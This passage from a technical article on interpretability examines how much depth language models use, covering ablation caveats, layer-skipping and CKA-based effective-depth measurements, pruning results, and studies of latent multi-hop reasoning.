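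Ordinary ablation has the same problem, and its severity depends on what replaces the ablated output. Rushing and Nanda recommend against replacing it with zero, because that tends to change the size of the residual stream the most. For one head in Pythia-160M, zeroing reduced the final normalization's divisor on every token they examined, while substituting the head's output from another text reduced it on 91% of them. They also suggest freezing the normalization or patching single paths. Freezing the normalization removes one source of compensation, but the result is then no longer what the model would do by itself.

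### Checks for each kind of claim

The right check depends on what the analyst wants to claim.

| Claim | Check |
|---|---|
| This component matters for the answer | Measure the direct and total effects. If they differ, find out which later components changed and whether the final divisor did. |
| Later components repair the damage | Weaken the component in steps, within its normal range. A steady response suggests a counterweight, and a sudden one suggests a backup. |
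| This component has no role | Patch it instead of relying on a gradient estimate. Then block later layers one at a time to see whether opposing effects appear. |
| Information travels from A through B to C | Change only what A sends to B, and pass only the resulting change in B on to C. Use the same prompts for every step. |
| This component writes nothing useful | Follow its output through later heads, and test whether it changes where they attend. |
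| This circuit belongs to this task | Ablate it on other tasks, and ablate other tasks' circuits on this one. Repeat with another scoring method and a smaller unit. |

Checking whether a list of important components is complete requires a different test. Kramár and colleagues set aside the highest-scoring components and patch random subsets of the rest. For each remaining component, they compare the average result for subsets that include it with the average for subsets that don't. From these comparisons they calculate an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect of any component left off the list.

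The calculation assumes that effects roughly add up, but it can also detect components that stand in for each other. Suppose the model needs only one of two heads, so removing either one does nothing and removing both lowers the logit by 1. If each subset includes each head with probability one half, subsets with the first head lower the logit by 0.5 on average, and subsets without it don't lower it. Patching the heads one at a time would give both a score of zero.

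## What whole-model measurements say about the depth language models use

Isolating paths requires running the model many times or training a replacement model, so most evidence about depth in large language models comes from coarser measurements on whole layers. Each of these measurements constrains only one aspect of path length, although people often interpret them as showing that models compute in few steps or in many.

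### Skipping one layer at a time

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, worked mainly with the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B and ten word problems from GSM8K. They ran the model normally, then ran it again with layer s switched off and let all later layers react. For every later layer l, they calculated

relative change = ‖u_l − ū_l‖ / ‖u_l‖

where u_l is the layer's normal update to the stream, ū_l is its update without layer s, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. They kept the largest value over all tokens and problems, because a model might need some layers only rarely.

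This test adds up every path from the skipped layer to the later one, whatever its length. In the linear example whose three layers write 1, 2 and 3 times what they read, layer 3 normally writes 18. Without layer 1, it reads 3 and writes 9, a relative change of 0.5. The missing 9 consists of 3 from the path through layers 1 and 3, and 6 from the path through all three layers.

Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B changed later layers' updates much less than skipping one in the first half. The late layers still mattered about as much as the early ones for the final prediction, so they seem to adjust it separately instead of building on one another. When the researchers skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later tokens, skipping second-half layers had almost no effect, except for a few at the very top. They found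 the same division between the two halves in the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 and in Qwen 3 8B and 14B.

Other measurements changed at about the same depth in Llama 3.1 70B. Updates became smaller relative to the residual stream and began to reinforce its direction, whereas many earlier updates had opposed it. The logit lens predictions began to match the model's final prediction.

These results support the claim that paths through several late layers in a row contribute little in most of these models, but they don't show that paths are short overall. A path could pass through all 40 layers of the first half and one layer of the second, with a length of up to 82. This is consistent with the joint computation that Kim and Lim saw grow during training, which became concentrated in a band of fairly early layers in Pythia-410M.

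Qwen 3 32B is an exception. Its early layers seem to make little use of one another's results from previous tokens, and most combining across tokens starts around layer 40. A division that holds in several models may therefore depend on their training.

### Whether harder problems use more depth

If a model solved a problem by computing one intermediate result after another, a problem with more steps should need later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score:

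d = Σ l · e_l / Σ e_l

Here e_l is the average effect that skipping layer l has on later layers at later tokens. The test used 20 problems at each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and 20 questions for each number of steps in MQuAKE, a set of multi-step factual questions. The score stayed flat as the difficulty or the number of steps increased.

A flat score is evidence that harder problems don't make the model rely more on later layers. But the score is an average layer position, so it can't show that path length stays the same. Suppose an easy question depends equally on layers 10 and 30, and a hard one depends equally on layers 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. Both score 20, although the hard question's path passes through five layers instead of two.

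Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, also found that effective depth changes little with task difficulty. They defined effective depth as the point where layers' updates stop opposing the residual stream and begin to reinforce it. In 64-layer Qwen 2.5 models, this point came 67–73% of the way through the network, both on everyday sentence completion and on the AIME mathematics contest. Versions trained to write out long chains of reasoning had no greater effective depth, which suggests that they improve by writing more steps rather than doing more within each one.

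Two other definitions, based on the logit lens, put the point at 88–97% in the same models. For one smaller model, one of these definitions put it at layers 20, 1 and 24 on three tasks. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. Even a stable measure of this kind would show where the network's behaviour changes without showing how many steps came before.

Averaging over a long answer can also hide differences between problems, because each token of a written-out solution may need only a small step from the text before it. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses questions with one-token answers. In a typical question, the model is given a story in which Michael has a son called John and John has a sister called Elizabeth, and it must complete a sentence about how Elizabeth is related to Michael. The stories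 contain 2 to 10 such relations.

In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the right answer began to appear in the logit lens several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Smaller models showed little difference, and most were inaccurate. Curth and colleagues found a clearer pattern after training all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task. But these models did worse on chains longer than those in their training data, perhaps because they had no unused layers left.

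An answer that appears at a later layer may have come through a longer path, but it may also have come through a short path that uses late layers, and the logit lens can't distinguish the two.

To test whether deeper models compute anything new, Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict the residual stream of the 48-layer Qwen 2.5 14B from that of the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the larger model seems to spread similar computations over more layers. This doesn't show that both take the same number of steps, because two models can reach similar intermediate states by paths of different lengths. The result also comes from only one pair of models.

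### A statistic that stays below 2

In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) use "effective depth" for a different quantity, which summarizes how similar the stream is from layer to layer. They measure similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA). It compares two sets of vectors over many texts and equals 1 if they differ only by a rotation and a change of scale. Let ρ(k) be the average CKA between streams k layers apart. For a model with L layers,

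D = L / (1 + 2 · Σ (1 − k/L) · ρ(k))

where k runs from 1 to L − 1. If the streams at different layers are unrelated, D equals L. If they are identical, D equals 1.

It is tempting to read D as the number of layers that do something different, but the residual stream keeps it low by construction. Suppose every layer adds an update with the same statistics as the others but uncorrelated with them, and ignore the embedding. The stream after i layers then has a CKA of i/j with the stream after j layers, because the later stream still contains all the earlier updates. With three layers, the similarities are 1/2 and 2/3 for neighbours and 1/3 for the outer pair, so ρ(1) = 7/12 and ρ(2) = 1/3. The formula gives

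D = 3 / (1 + 2 · (2/3 · 7/12 + 1/3 · 1/3)) = 1.5

In general, D = 2L/(L + 1), which is below 2 for any number of layers. Gahtan and colleagues measured real models on 10,000 passages of web text and use this value as a reference for them.

| Models | Layers | D | Reference value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, five sizes from 70M to 1.4B | 6–24 | 1.23–1.46 | 1.71–1.92 |
| OLMo-2, 1B, 7B and 13B | 16–40 | 1.12–1.18 | 1.88–1.95 |
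| Qwen3.5, five sizes from 0.8B to 27B | 24–64 | 1.08–1.34 | 1.92–1.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1.47 | 1.94 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 1.54 | 1.94 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 2.30 | 1.96 |

Fifteen of the sixteen models fall below the reference, and the exception, Gemma, also falls below it when the researchers rescale each token's vector to the same length before averaging. The gap mostly reflects correlations between the updates of different layers. The real residual streams are still more varied than a simple model with the same update sizes and average correlations predicts.

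A low D supports the claim that successive layers read similar streams, but it can't show whether the layers work in sequence. For example, suppose two models each receive random bits, each +1 or −1. In the first model, layer j copies bit j into an empty slot in the stream. In the second, layer j multiplies bit j by the number the previous layer wrote and puts the result in an empty slot. In both models, different layers write uncorrelated numbers, so D is the same if we again ignore the embedding. Yet each layer of the first model works alone, while the last number in the second depends on a chain through all the layers.

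Another reason to interpret D/L cautiously is that its values in networks with random weights differed from those in the trained models by at most 0.018. Training therefore changes D/L only modestly, even though it enormously changes what a model can do.

### Removing layers

For models with at least 7 billion parameters, D/L is about 0.02 to 0.05. D measures the similarity of streams, so this ratio is not the share of layers a model needs to perform a particular task. Pruning studies, which delete layers to make models smaller, test how well a model still performs such a task. Gahtan and colleagues point out that these studies usually report that 25–50% of layers can be removed. If D/L were the share of layers needed, that figure would be at least 95%.

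If a model still passes a test after losing layers, the test doesn't require paths longer than the longest one left. For example, an 80-layer model has paths of up to 160 components, and after losing 40 layers it has none longer than 80. As with the image networks described earlier, the intact model may still have used the longer paths, and the remaining paths may still be long.

The limit also depends on the task. Csordás and colleagues cite work by Gromov and colleagues in which removing half of a model's layers had little effect on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, but a larger effect on mathematics. Pruning methods often remove layers whose input and output are similar. Kim and Lim compared choosing layers by similarity with choosing them by joint computation. The two methods often agreed in Pythia but diverged in Amber, so similarity isn't a dependable sign that a layer works independently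 of other layers.

### Questions whose second step needs the first

Some questions let us infer a minimum for the depth a model uses. To name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model must first find the year, 1984, and then the country, the United States. If it answers without writing out any intermediate steps, at least two components must have acted in sequence, unless the model took a shortcut such as associating Johansson directly with the United States.

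In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues tested models on questions that require combining two facts, excluding those whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models still combined the facts 80% of the time when the intermediate result was a country, but only 5% when it was a year.

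Even when a model answers correctly without shortcuts, we can't infer the length of the path that carries the answer to the logits. The intermediate result may only determine where a later head attends, as in induction, and that path could then have length 1.

Internal evidence suggests that language models often carry out the steps in layer order. *Turbo Connection* (2026) cites a finding by Biran and colleagues that language models handle the first step in lower layers and the second in higher ones. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar division in a model trained on two-step questions, with the change at layer 5. In other experiments, researchers copied a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one, and the model answered more questions correctly, probably because it had originally computed the intermediate result too late to use it.

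The order is less clear for longer chains. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) decoded the streams of GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B by inserting vectors from them into a separate prompt and reading the text that followed. On two-step questions in Llama 3, the intermediate result first became readable at the question's subject, at layer 4.6 on average, and the answer at the last token, at layer 10.1. On four-step questions, the answer became readable at layer 4.2, before the first intermediate result at layer 5.6. The model may therefore recall a likely answer early by association and select it later, so a correct answer to a four-step question doesn't prove that the model took four steps in sequence.

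Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested open models with written reasoning turned off in *ImplicitHop*. They kept only chains of facts in which the model knew every fact and could not skip a link. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron combined two facts from memory 37–64% of the time, and four or more facts at most 12% of the time. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains, all three models combined two facts every time and three facts at least 94% of the time. With six facts, Kimi's accuracy was 29% and the other two models were at chance.

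These models evidently have enough layers for three sequential steps, so a shortage of layers alone can't explain why they fail when they have to recall two facts. Looking up a fact in the weights may take more components than finding it in the prompt, or the layers that store the second fact may come too early. The figures also don't set a limit for closed models, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answers some four- or five-step questions without written reasoning.

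Smaller models can fail at two-step lookups even when the prompt supplies every fact. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing when it had to find a birth year through one of these links. Models of that size typically have about 30 layers, which is enough for two steps, but these models hadn't learned to use them that way.

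Whether a model can combine two facts also depends on how it learned them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and other models on invented facts. The models could combine an invented fact with a real one but failed to combine two invented facts, even though the number of layers was the same in both cases.

Adding depth doesn't necessarily help. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) compared a standard transformer with looped ones, which run the same layers more than once. Trained to predict every token, as language models normally are, a standard transformer and two looped designs answered almost no two-step questions whose intermediate result was absent from the two-step training examples. Zhang and Chen then built looped models that turn the intermediate result into a token embedding before the second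 pass. Two of the three versions answered almost all such questions when trained only on the answers. When the models were trained on every token, accuracy rose and then declined, although they still recalled both facts.

Depth does become a limit once a model has learned to take the steps in order. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on questions of two, three and four steps. The number of layers required grew linearly with the number of steps, and the amount of training data required grew exponentially. A model can therefore fail on a longer question because it has too few layers, or because it saw too few examples to learn a path its layers could support.
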